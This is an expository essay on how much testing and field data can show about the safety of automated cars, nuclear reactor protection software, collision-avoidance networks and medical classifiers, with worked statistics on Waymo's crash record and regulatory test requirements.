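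The guarantee applies to a single undiscovered type, so it is narrower than the word "complete" suggests. If a type has a probability of one in 10,000, the chance that 46,561 scenarios include it is about 99 per cent. If there were 100 such types, the chance of including all of them would be about 38 per cent. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025), which applies the method to motorway data, nevertheless states the guarantee for all types more common than *p_new*.

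Types below the threshold can also add up. Suppose 10 per cent of driving consists of 10,000 types, each with a probability of one in 100,000. After 50,000 scenarios, the types still unseen make up about 6 per cent of driving, although each is ten times rarer than one in 10,000. The Good-Turing estimate would also be about 6 per cent, because about 3,000 of the 50,000 scenarios would be of types that occurred exactly once.

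Hauer and colleagues warn that more recording in the flatlands is unlikely to reveal scenarios that are common in the mountains. They also assume independent samples and admit that *p_new* is hard to choose. They invented three of the four distributions in their experiments.

Coverage is easier to measure than completeness. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) measure whether collected scenarios cover all relevant aspects of the operational design domain, and whether they capture everything relevant in the driving data. They test their metrics on more than 200,000 motorway scenarios in ten categories. But if the description of the domain has no entry for animals, a database can cover every entry and still contain no kangaroos. The researchers leave measuring completeness to future work. *Scenario-Based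 Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (2021), a proposal for approving automated vehicles in Singapore, had already called this an open research topic.

### Whether openness makes uncertainty irreducible

A sceptic could argue from all this that testing can never settle how safe a car is in an open domain:

1. Nobody can list all the relevant situations.
2. Every finite test therefore leaves some of them out.
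3. A learned component may fail in a situation it has never met, however well it handles similar ones.
4. A test provides no information about the situations it leaves out.
5. So a risk of unknown size remains after every test, and more testing cannot reduce this uncertainty.

A random sample of real driving provides information about the surprises it leaves out, while a test built from scenarios that engineers pick from a list provides little or none. In Koopman's example with 100,000 kinds of surprise, a billion miles of driving reveal only 1 per cent of the kinds. But the car encounters about 1,000 surprises in those miles, so the developer knows the overall rate of surprises to within about 6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The developer doesn't have to name the other 99,000 kinds, because the ones that occurred represent them.

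Pretschner, Hauer and Schmidt show that testing with recorded drives is generally equivalent to purely random testing. They consider this a weakness because they want tests that find faults. But randomness is an advantage for estimating a failure rate, as long as the car under test does the driving and encounters the situations its own behaviour causes.

Knowing the failure rate still doesn't tell an engineer what to repair. Testing also can't practically confirm very low failure rates because it would take too long, and it would take just as long in a closed domain.

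The sceptic has a much better argument, which is that driving conditions change. A random sample measures the failure rate only in the traffic it came from. Suppose a new type of electric scooter goes on sale after the test. The car meets one in a dangerous position once per 10,000 kilometres and hits it one time in 100, which adds one collision per million kilometres. Driving a hundred times as far in the year before would not have revealed this. The same problem arises when the car moves to another place. Koopman mentions the chairs that people put out to reserve parking spaces, and the "Pittsburgh left", in which a driver turns across oncoming traffic just as the light goes green. A random sample of driving in a city without these customs would include neither, however large the sample was.

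Developers therefore cannot list every situation a car may meet in an open domain, and they cannot rely on earlier samples when conditions change over time or from place to place. They can reduce the uncertainty by driving after the change, but only the distance covered since the change counts, much as with software updates. Past changes may indicate how often to expect new ones, though not how the car will respond to them. People's reactions to automated cars are especially hard to sample, because a developer must first put enough cars on the road for people to adapt.

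### A probability model of the whole domain

If random driving is too slow, a developer might try to write down what a random sample would contain. Wiesbrock (2026) proposes a way to do this in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, a technical report published in September by a Berlin software company.

Wiesbrock starts from the problem illustrated by the shortage of night images in the stop-sign example. An image classifier that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs has an accuracy of 90.7 per cent in Germany, where there are about four cats for every three dogs. Testers who use a different mix of cats and dogs will measure a different accuracy.

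For a driverless train, the equivalent of the cat-to-dog ratio is an enormous set of probabilities. Engineers first draw up an ontology, a structured description of everything that can occur in the domain. It might divide track sections by length and curvature, signals by state and position, and the weather by wind and temperature. Every combination of these classes is an abstract test case and needs a probability. Nobody could write down or maintain so many numbers, so the engineers specify only how common each property is by itself and how the properties depend on one another, for example that summer is warmer than winter. An algorithm then calculates the probability of each combination.

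Testers can then draw cases from the model, or assign existing test results to its classes and reweight them, as in importance sampling. They can also use the model to help decide when to stop. Suppose the criterion permits one failure in 1,000 cases and the developer expects the true rate to be half that. Telling the two rates apart with a 5 per cent risk of error in each direction takes about 31,500 tests by Wiesbrock's formula.

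All of these calculations assume that the ontology covers the domain completely. A situation missing from it has zero probability in the model, so no test drawn from the model will include it, and the stopping rule will be satisfied regardless. The classes also have to be fine enough that the failure rate is about the same throughout each one. Wiesbrock admits that this is hardly possible to achieve systematically with realistic resources. He argues that any approximation of the real frequencies is better than none, and reports that in his experiments even rough models did better than choosing combinations without regard to frequency. A rough model may be enough to compare two systems, but not to estimate an absolute failure rate.

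Developers could at least measure the model's gaps by sorting randomly recorded situations into its classes. If 3,000 independent situations all fit a class, developers can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 situations fall outside the model. The model is also easier to dispute than a set of recordings, because customers and auditors can see which frequencies the developer assumed.

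An average over the whole domain can hide a bad result in part of it, even if every frequency is correct. Wiesbrock imagines a train that is allowed to miss at most one in 100 million people on the track. It misses one in 10 billion people with light skin and one in 50 million with dark skin. If the groups are the same size, the average roughly meets the limit. Wiesbrock concludes that the limit must apply to each group separately.

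### From clear weather to rain

Patel and Jung take the same approach to distance and weather. They use the rejection thresholds described earlier to test whether a laser-scanner detector that meets a target under one condition still meets it under another. The test can show that it does, show that it does not, or be inconclusive.

The result depends mainly on what counts as one independent observation. The labelled frames in nuScenes are only half a second apart, so strictly speaking a whole recording of about 20 seconds is one observation. The researchers counted both ways, in 240 comparisons that reuse the same recordings:

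| | Counting frames | Counting recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons with a definite result | 168 | 5 |
| Limit of 1% wrong detections | Broken after some changes of distance and dataset | Always left open or impossible to test |
| Limit of 10%, from clear weather to rain | Broken for at least one measure of uncertainty | Never shown to be broken |

With one threshold chosen in clear weather, the average share of wrong detections rose from 9 per cent to 17 per cent in rain. A standard score for how well the detector's uncertainty separates right from wrong detections rose slightly, from 0.844 to 0.856, so a developer who monitored only that score would have missed the increase in wrong detections. The rain recordings come from different places with different traffic, so rain may not have caused the increase.

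To show that the 1 per cent limit holds under a single condition, the developer needs at least 299 recordings to choose a threshold and another 368 to test it, with no wrong detections among those accepted in any of them. The part of nuScenes that Patel and Jung used has 24 daytime recordings in rain. At 20 seconds each, the 667 recordings would total less than four hours of rain, but they have to come from unrelated occasions. Ten conditions that can each be present or absent have 1,024 combinations, which would require about 683,000 recordings. The test also works only for conditions that someone has thought to name.

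### Restricting the domain and detecting the exit

If a target fails under some condition, Patel and Jung suggest choosing a new threshold for the target, compensating elsewhere in the vehicle or excluding the condition from the operational design domain. Exclusion is the simplest option, but a taxi service that stops in the rain earns nothing on wet days. Exclusion also removes only dangers that engineers can describe, so a car that drives only on dry motorways in daylight can still meet a ladder that has fallen off a van.

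The car also has to detect when it leaves its operating domain. Suppose it meets unexpected heavy rain once per 1,000 kilometres, its rain detector misses one such occasion in 100, and the car crashes in one of 50 cases where it drives on after a miss. Even with driving restricted to the domain, there would still be one crash per 5 million kilometres from this cause. To show that the detector misses at most one occasion in 100, the developer needs to observe about 300 occasions without a miss, which takes about 300,000 kilometres of driving. Engineers can save time by staging rain on a test track, but they can do this only for conditions that someone has foreseen.

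The boundary may be unclear. The rain label in nuScenes does not distinguish falling rain from a wet road, and Koopman describes a damp road that a system trained on dry and wet roads might treat as either. Patel and Jung point out that a rain signal's errors must count against the detector's target. The developer can avoid the signal by using a single threshold strict enough for all conditions. When Patel and Jung tried this for near and far objects, the detector discarded more correct detections at close range than it would have with a threshold chosen for that range.

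Unfamiliar situations are harder to detect than rain, because there is no particular thing to look for. The car has to recognise that a situation is beyond its abilities. Koopman writes that machine learning tends to be overconfident in these cases, and he considers the problem far from solved.

### What the car does next

A car that recognises its limits can stop, but stopping also carries risks. Koopman and Widen (2024) describe automated vehicles that immobilise themselves to avoid a crash and then obstruct emergency vehicles. They note that current safety terminology does not primarily address this kind of loss. A developer who counts only collisions would record such a stop as a success even if it delayed an ambulance. A more sensitive detector misses fewer exits from the operating domain but causes more needless stops.

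Alternatively, the car can ask a remote assistant for help. According to Koopman, this works only if the car asks in time, the assistant understands the scene, there is enough time and control to resolve it, and the assistant makes no mistake. If each step succeeds in 99 per cent of the cases that reach it, about 4 per cent of difficult situations still go wrong. Understanding the scene can take tens of seconds, and the assistant may have to review what happened before the call, for instance to find out whether a pedestrian on the ground tripped or was hit.

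### Monitoring after release

Only observation of cars in use can reveal changes that nobody predicted. As Betschinske and colleagues explain, ISO 21448 requires developers to define a process for monitoring cars in operation, which includes checking whether the residual risk estimated at release was accurate. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) adds that developers can collect some of the data only in customers' vehicles, including data on unexpected driver takeovers and the system's emergency manoeuvres.

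Customers and other road users bear the risk until the operator notices the change. For example, a fleet that drives a million kilometres a day and has one harmful event per 10 million kilometres would have about three a month. Suppose a new hazard doubles the rate to six. Even at the old rate, about 8 per cent of months would have six or more events, so one such month is weak evidence of a change. After three months, the operator would have counted about 18 events instead of the expected nine. At the old rate, a count that high would occur by chance in only about one in 200 such periods, but by then the new hazard would have caused about nine harmful events.

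## Road driving: what fleet mileage can establish

Driverless taxis have now driven far enough for these calculations to be applied to real crashes. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles in five American cities with nobody at the wheel. This is just short of the minimum distance that a well-known 2016 calculation gave for showing that automated cars kill no more people per mile than human drivers do.

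### RAND's distances

Kalra and Paddock (2016) made the calculation in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. They started from American road statistics for 2013, when 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven. By the failure-free formula, a developer needs 275 million miles without a death to show that its cars are no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. Injuries and crashes are far more common, so testing for them takes less driving:

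| Goal, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if no event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a 20% improvement | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row also gives a car that really is 20 per cent safer an 80 per cent chance of success. If *A* is the human rate and *R* the car's true rate, the distance is

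n = R × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (A − R))²

The closer the two rates, the longer the test. Showing an improvement of 5 per cent would take 215 billion miles.

The formula replaces the Poisson distribution with a normal curve, which makes it unreliable for large improvements in safety. For a car ten times as safe as human drivers, it gives 70 million miles, far less than even a test with no deaths needs. A Poisson test that allows one death takes 435 million miles, and a car that safe would pass it 92 per cent of the time.

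Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety", and recommended pilot studies and regulations that change as evidence comes in. Their calculations still hold, but fleets have grown. Waymo's cars cover more than 4 million miles a week, so in under six weeks they drive as far as RAND's hypothetical fleet would in a year.

### What the labels would cost

A developer who wants to test the perception software by itself also needs the correct answer for every camera frame. Gottschalk and colleagues estimated the cost of those labels for Germany. Their best case is the one described earlier, with 1.5 trillion frames:

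| Assumption | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Human driving per fatal accident | 250 million km | 2.5 billion km |
| Distance per useful frame | 10 m | 1 m |
| Confidence level | 95% | 99.99% |
| Required improvement on human drivers | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| Share of the permitted risk left for perception | 1/2 | 1/10 |
| Time to label a frame | 5 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Hourly wage | €9.19 | €15 |
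| **Frames** | 1.5 trillion | 23,000 trillion |
| **Cost** | €1.16 trillion | €518,000 trillion |

Even the best case comes to a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. (For the worst case, the paper's text has 51,800 trillion euros, but its own factors multiply to ten times that.)

The researchers admit that several of these inputs are ad hoc assumptions. They also kept frames that show no other road user, because some fatal accidents with driver-assistance systems began in scenes that a person would have considered harmless. Counting injuries instead of deaths would reduce the data required by a factor of about a hundred.

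The estimate assumes that a person labels every frame. The developer of a driverless fleet doesn't have to label 271 million miles of video to find out whether a car hit someone. But fleet mileage shows only how often the whole car crashes, so the developer has to investigate each crash to find out whether perception was at fault.

### What Waymo's record supports

American regulators require operators to report even minor contact with another vehicle, a person or property. The news site Infobae, in *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), counted 797 such reports for Waymo in six months. This count is no use for comparison with human drivers, because people rarely report a scratch. According to Waymo, 41 per cent of its reported collisions changed the vehicles' speed by less than one mile per hour.

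The company therefore compares outcomes that are harder to overlook. In June, Waymo (2026) reported 94 per cent fewer serious-or-fatal crashes than its human benchmark over 220 million miles. The figures on its data page now cover 271 million. Waymo publishes the percentages and the number of crashes avoided, from which the approximate counts follow:

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected of human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
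|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Death alone | not published | not published | no claim | none |

The intervals are Poisson intervals for the Waymo counts, calculated as if the human rate were exact. Their precision depends almost entirely on the number of crashes in the smaller group, so Waymo is right to tell some critics that it hardly matters how small its mileage is beside the three trillion miles Americans drive each year.

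The data are less conclusive for individual cities. The page lists a 100 per cent reduction in serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Human drivers would have had about ten such crashes over the distance Waymo drove in Los Angeles, and a fleet only as safe as they are would have had about a 1 in 20,000 chance of having none. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had about two, and a fleet only as safe as they are would have had a 15 per cent chance of having none. The Atlanta result is also compatible with a serious-injury crash rate one and a half times that of human drivers.

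Results also differ by type of crash. Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that the benchmark predicts for human drivers. They were in 88 injury crashes in which the front of one vehicle hit the rear of another, compared with a predicted 169. These front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only a sixth of those predicted for human drivers. The totals do not show which vehicle hit the other, so they cannot be used to determine whether needless braking by Waymo's cars contributed.

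### Deaths

Waymo does not publish deaths separately, on the grounds that its mileage is still too short for a statistically significant result. At most three of the crashes in the table can have been fatal, since the category of serious injuries includes deaths. Depending on how many were, the upper limit on the rate of fatal crashes per 100 million miles, at 95 per cent confidence, is:

| Fatal crashes counted | After 220 million miles | After 271 million miles |
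|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 2.9 |

With no deaths, Waymo would have come within two weeks' driving of RAND's 275 million miles. It would already have beaten a more recent benchmark, the American death rate for 2022, which *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts at about 1.34 per 100 million miles. With even one death, Waymo could not claim to match either benchmark.

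Neither benchmark fits well, because both count people killed on all American roads, including motorways, whereas Waymo counts its own vehicles in crashes on city streets. The difference in units matters because one crash often involves more than one vehicle. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A driver who has three crashes per million miles looks about 60 per cent more dangerous than average when compared with the crash rate, but slightly safer when compared with the crashed-vehicle rate.

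In the spring of 2027, the fleet should reach the 435 million miles that the one-death test requires. If it has had two fatal crashes by then, it will need about 580 million miles.

In the meantime, Waymo cites simulations in which its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with the Waymo software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the one who had to react. The experiment is a good test of whether the software repeats fatal human mistakes, but it cannot reveal mistakes that only the software would make, because all the scenes came from crashes that people had caused.

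### Fault and the choice of benchmark

Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault. Suppose its record contained one fatal crash, in which a speeding driver hit a stationary Waymo car. Excluding that crash would lower the limit in the table from 1.7 to 1.1. But the human statistics also include many drivers whom somebody else hit, and excluding blameless crashes helps an operator only if the human benchmark still includes them. If half of the human drivers were blameless, the same rule would cut a benchmark of 1.34 to 0.67, and Waymo would be further from matching it than before.

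Waymo declines to assign fault because that is a legal question. It refers instead to insurance claims, which come closer to measuring blame. In a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers.

The estimated reduction also depends on how the human benchmark is calculated. The benchmark for injury crashes includes a correction for the 32 per cent that are never reported to the police. Without it, the reduction would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. The benchmark also varies by city, from 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Within each city, Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, but it lacks the data to adjust for the time of day.

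The strongest dispute is over which human drivers Waymo should be compared with. In *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, Jacobs points out that the human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Critics quoted by Infobae add that the human fleet includes old cars, so the comparison may mostly show the benefit of automatic emergency braking. Waymo answers that it wants to measure its effect on traffic as it is, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. The reductions in insurance claims were still 86 and 90 per cent when the comparison was with the newest human-driven cars.

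A rough calculation suggests that Waymo's cars would still have fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers who were sober, attentive and rested. According to Kalra and Paddock, alcohol, distraction and fatigue play a part in 41, 10 and 2.5 per cent of fatal crashes. If the same percentages applied to serious-injury crashes, and excluding these drivers removed 53.5 per cent of the crashes in the benchmark, about 27 would remain, compared with Waymo's three. That would be a reduction of 89 per cent, or 67 per cent at the pessimistic end of the interval. For deaths, halving the benchmark would roughly double the mileage needed.

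### An independent count

Waymo's researchers have published their method and earlier results in peer-reviewed journals. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) recounts that they found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles and later extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles. But peer review does not make a company's own study independent, and Quartz reports that critics want more outside evaluations.

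The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers reviewed federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and judged whether an ordinary driver would have reported each crash to the police. This left 22 per cent of the 736 crashes on public roads in which the automation was driving. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers. Accounting for chance variation alone, the interval around that reduction is roughly 60 to 76 per cent.

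None of the intervals includes the uncertainty in the judgement about reporting. If people would have reported twice as many of those crashes as judged, the reduction would be 37 per cent. It would disappear only if they would have reported about three times as many.

IIHS found a reduction of only 35 per cent in San Francisco, while Waymo's page gives 90 per cent for injuries there. The two figures cover different outcomes and periods, and Waymo's weighting raises the human benchmark for dense districts, but it is unclear how much each of these contributes to the gap. In Austin, where Waymo had driven little, its crash rate was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers.

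Jacobs notes that half of Waymo's crashes in this study happened on streets with speed limits below 25 miles per hour, compared with 8 per cent for human drivers. This suggests that the cars tend to take slow streets, which would make their crashes milder. Passengers benefit from milder crashes whatever the cause, but the difference in streets is a reason not to expect the same reduction on faster roads.

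IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because operators must report crashes but not mileage, and no other company publishes its mileage voluntarily. Harkey, the institute's president, considers the current reporting system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion.

Infobae also reports Koopman's objection that aggregate figures can serve as public relations and play down unusual failures and traffic jams. The counting rules do leave out some harm. To match police data, Waymo excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car may have contributed. The comparison therefore omits a driver who swerves around a stopped Waymo and hits a lamp post. It also omits harm to a patient whose ambulance could not get past.

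### Evidence that came after deployment

Waymo had none of this mileage when it first let its cars drive without anyone at the wheel. Humans have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so showing that the cars do better would take about 14 million miles without a serious crash. The first peer-reviewed comparison covered half that distance, so it could not have supported a claim about serious injuries even if it had recorded none.

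Collecting such evidence on public roads can harm people. Over the distance required for a failure-free test at 95 per cent confidence, cars exactly at the limit would cause an average of three of the events being measured, or three deaths if the limit is on deaths. A developer can use trained drivers to prevent this, but then has to work out which of their interventions prevented a crash.

Waymo uses a safety case with its own acceptance criteria to decide whether each new software version is ready. It does not present its crash statistics as the reason for releasing the cars, but uses them afterwards to check whether that process works. The statistics combine all driverless miles across many versions of the software and hardware, because splitting them by version would leave too few crashes in each group.

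This is less of a problem for serious injuries than it was for deaths in the earlier calculation of how far a fleet can drive between updates. Between the March and June figures, Waymo's count of serious crashes appears to have stayed at three, while the number expected of human drivers rose from about 50 to 58. Cars no safer than human drivers would have about a 1 in 3,000 chance of getting through such a quarter without a serious crash. A late police report could still change the count, and the quarter may include several software versions.

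The company also expects its process to produce similar results in new places. By Littlewood and Strigini's rule for development methods, five successes in five cities give a six-in-seven probability of success in the next city, if the cities are comparable. None of the five gets much snow, and the published comparison leaves out motorways.

### BMW's traffic-jam system

BMW obtained approval for its first Level 3 system by a different route. A Level 2 system steers and brakes but the driver has to keep watching, while a Level 3 system lets the driver look away until it signals them to take over. BMW's works only in motorway traffic jams, at up to 60 kilometres per hour.

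Germany has about 1.1 deaths per billion kilometres of motorway driving, according to Gottschalk and colleagues. Matching that rate in a failure-free test would take 2.7 billion kilometres, or 45 million hours at the system's top speed. Deaths in slow traffic are presumably rarer still, which would make the test even longer. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, the account of the method that BMW's engineer Werling wrote with three outside specialists, calls this problem the "Approval Trap". It describes a way around it in four steps:

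1. Engineers list the hazard scenarios, such as a pedestrian in the lane.
2. They design redundant channels whose weaknesses they can identify and measure separately.
3. For each scenario, they estimate how often it occurs and how often each component fails in it, from designed experiments, field data and expert knowledge.
4. A simulation draws random values for all these quantities, runs the scenario many times and adds up the risk. A sensitivity analysis then identifies the assumptions that affect the result most, so that the engineers know where to collect more data.

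In one example, a car brakes when at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 representative encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. With a flat prior, their estimated failure probabilities are 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the failures are independent, the estimated probability that the car fails to brake is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. To reach a similar estimate by testing the car as a whole, engineers would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure.

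Most of that saving comes from assuming that the sensors fail independently. With a correlation of 0.01 between each pair of sensors, the failure probability could be about six times as high. Werling and colleagues assume independence because the sensors are of three different types (a camera, a laser scanner and a radar), and they call the example a first analysis. They also warn that the numbers in their examples are not realistic, so readers cannot use them to check the risk of the actual car.

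BMW could make this argument before any customer used the system, and can use it to trace a high risk to a particular sensor or scenario. But the argument depends on a complete list of hazard scenarios and a realistic simulation. Waymo's crash count doesn't depend on either, because a hazard that nobody listed still appears in the count once someone is hurt. Relying on a list is much more reasonable for a slow motorway jam, which has no oncoming traffic and few pedestrians, than for a city centre.

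BMW still used field data, and how much driving regulators should expect at Level 3 is unsettled. Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft of ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification for automated driving, according to which about as much road testing is appropriate for Level 3 systems as for current Level 2 systems. They object that a validation distance derived for Level 3 in the same way as for Level 2 would be far too long to drive.

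Both positions make sense if road testing serves a different purpose at each level of automation. In an example from *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, a Level 2 lane-keeping system is allowed to fail once per 1,000 hours because the driver can usually correct it. A developer can show that it meets this limit with 3,000 failure-free hours. If a Level 3 system is allowed only one dangerous failure in 10 million hours, 3,000 hours is one ten-thousandth of the testing required. Those hours can expose a bad sensor or an unrealistic simulation, but the developer has to support the claimed failure rate with the component tests and the model that combines them.

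## Which kinds of system can reach which standard

For a car that may fail dangerously once in 10 million hours, 3,000 clean hours are almost no evidence. For a system that shuts down a nuclear reactor, 46,000 simulated emergencies without a failure can support the strictest claim that British inspectors normally accept for a computer, and a test rig might get through them in weeks. Six features of a system and its test explain most of this gap:

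- *How often the system has to act.* A system that acts once a year and fails one time in 10,000 fails about once in 10,000 years. At ten decisions a second, the same failure probability means a failure every 17 minutes or so.
- *How fast a test runs.* Butler and Finelli found that a system that rarely acts, but that testers can exercise quickly, might need only days of testing where a flight-control computer would need a million years.
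- *Whether anyone knows the right answer.* A tester cannot count a failure that nobody recognises.
- *Whether engineers can list the conditions.* If they know which events call on the system and how often each occurs, they can draw tests in the right proportions.
- *How often the system changes.* A test result belongs to the version that produced it.
- *Whether the system behaves the same when tested.* Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected laboratory emissions tests and fully cleaned the exhaust only then. No number of laboratory tests would have revealed what the cars emitted on the road.

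### Reactor protection

A reactor protection system compares measurements such as temperature, pressure and coolant flow with fixed limits, and shuts the reactor down when a measurement crosses its limit. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) tells its inspectors how many tests such a system needs in *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023). To show a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁴ per demand at 99 per cent confidence, an operator needs about 46,000 tests without a failure. About 7,000 are enough at 50 per cent confidence, which ONR accepts for best estimates in a risk model of the whole plant but not for justifying the system itself.

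Bishop and Povyakalo (2020) explain why such a test is feasible in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*. Operators normally reset the protection system after each shutdown, so every test can start from the same state and no test affects the next. If the response doesn't depend on how long the system has been waiting, testers can also run years' worth of emergencies back to back. Engineers can list the events that should cause a shutdown, such as a loss of coolant or a failed pump, and estimate how often each occurs. The right answer is easy to determine because it is always to shut down.

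At one test a minute, 46,000 tests take 32 days, and the software stays unchanged for long enough to complete them. According to *Statistical testing validates new protection software for nuclear power stations*, the University of Bristol's account of its own research, the energy company EDF planned in 2017 to run 50,000 tests on the final software release for the reactors at Hinkley Point C.

A system that always shut the reactor down would pass this test perfectly, so separate evidence is needed to show that the system avoids needless shutdowns. ONR treats needless shutdowns as events that could start an accident.

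Testers often cannot test the whole protection system on a rig at once. Bishop and Povyakalo show how to combine tests of its parts without assuming that the parts fail independently. Suppose a system has three different programs and fails when two of them fail. In the worst case, two programs share a fault and always fail on the same demands. A test of either one can then expose the fault, so 23,000 failure-free tests of each program count as 46,000 tests of the shared fault. The operator needs 69,000 tests in total to claim a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand for the whole system, with no extra credit for having three programs.

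ONR considers 10⁻⁴ the lowest failure probability that can currently be justified for a single computer-based safety system. In a common position that ONR publishes, nuclear regulators from several countries call for "extreme caution" with claims of a lower probability. The limit depends on more than test time, since the 460,000 tests needed for a claim of 10⁻⁵ would take less than a year at one a minute. The simulated emergencies also have to match real ones, and the software that generates them needs its own validation. Suppose the protection software always fails on one kind of event that makes up one demand in 5,000. If engineers believe this event is a hundred times rarer and generate tests accordingly, the 46,000 tests needed for a claim of 10⁻⁴ have a 91 per cent chance of containing none. The operator would then claim 10⁻⁴ for a system whose failure probability is twice that.

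For more protection, the plant needs a second system. At Sizewell B, the required failure probability for both systems together was 10⁻⁷, typically split into 10⁻³ for the computer-based primary system and 10⁻⁴ for the secondary one. The operator could justify multiplying these numbers only by arguing that the secondary system was simple hardware. ONR considers it an open question whether two complex computer systems fail independently, and still expects a simple hardware backup in such cases. The common position also rules out combining four systems, each with a failure probability of one in ten, to claim one in 10,000.

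A neural network could in principle undergo the same 46,000 tests, because the calculation doesn't depend on what is inside the software. But ONR wants test results to supplement evidence of excellent development and an independent examination, which for the most critical systems includes rigorous analysis of the source code. Examining a network's millions of trained numbers reveals much less than examining source code. Without a sufficiently robust case, ONR's inspectors would credit a computer-based system with a failure probability no lower than about 0.3 per demand.

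*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC), notes that existing standards were not written with AI in mind. The regulators expect AI to be very hard to justify where the consequences of failure are highest, and they suggest pairing it with the simplest possible technology that can stop its failures from causing harm.

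### Collision-avoidance networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system that advises unmanned aircraft to turn left, turn right or carry on. Its designers calculated the best advice for a huge number of situations and stored it in a table of about two gigabytes. Researchers then trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce an early version of that table in much less memory. Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the speeds of both aircraft.

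Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved properties of these networks for every permitted input. One such property is that a network advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is close and approaching from the left. The proof works by searching for a counterexample:

1. Each of a network's 300 internal units either passes on its input or outputs zero. Once it is fixed which units do which, the whole network reduces to linear equations.
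2. The solver adds the conditions "the other aircraft is close and to the left" and "the advice is something other than a strong right turn", and looks for five input numbers that satisfy everything.
3. There are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of unit settings, far too many to try. The solver starts with loose limits on the units and splits a unit into its two cases only when it has to.
4. If no solution remains, the property holds for all inputs in the range. If there is a solution, engineers have a concrete failure to study.

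A solver's proof that a system has a property requires no assumption about how often each encounter happens. If the solver is correct, no permitted input can violate the property, which is a much stronger result than a low failure rate.

A proof that a system has a property doesn't show that the property is the right one. Rushby considers wrong requirements the main source of failure in safety-critical systems. Engineers may also write specifications that contradict each other, and a solver can prove anything from a contradiction.

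For ACAS Xu, the properties concerned single pieces of advice, but the system is meant to avoid a collision over a whole encounter. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, examined whole encounters and found some that end in a collision, even assuming perfect sensors, aircraft that follow advice instantly, and an intruder that flies straight. Even a successful proof under these assumptions would not establish how often sensors are wrong or intruders turn, which requires data.

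Most learned components have inputs that are harder to specify than these. An engineer can define "close and to the left" as a range of distances and angles, but nobody can define a pedestrian as a range of pixel values. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) adds that methods for certifying resistance to small image changes cover only narrow classes of change and don't scale to large networks. It concludes that engineers have to rely on testing instead.

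### Medical image classifiers

A program that looks for disease in medical images can meet its usual standard with a few hundred patients, because the standard is modest. Suppose a manufacturer has to show that its classifier detects more than 85 per cent of diseased cases, and that the true share, called its sensitivity, is 90 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance of success and a 5 per cent risk of passing a classifier at the limit, the number of diseased cases is

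n = ((1.645 × √(0.85 × 0.15) + 0.842 × √(0.90 × 0.10)) / (0.90 − 0.85))²

or about 280. If one patient in 20 has the disease, the manufacturer must examine about 5,600 people to find them, unless it recruits from a group at higher risk.

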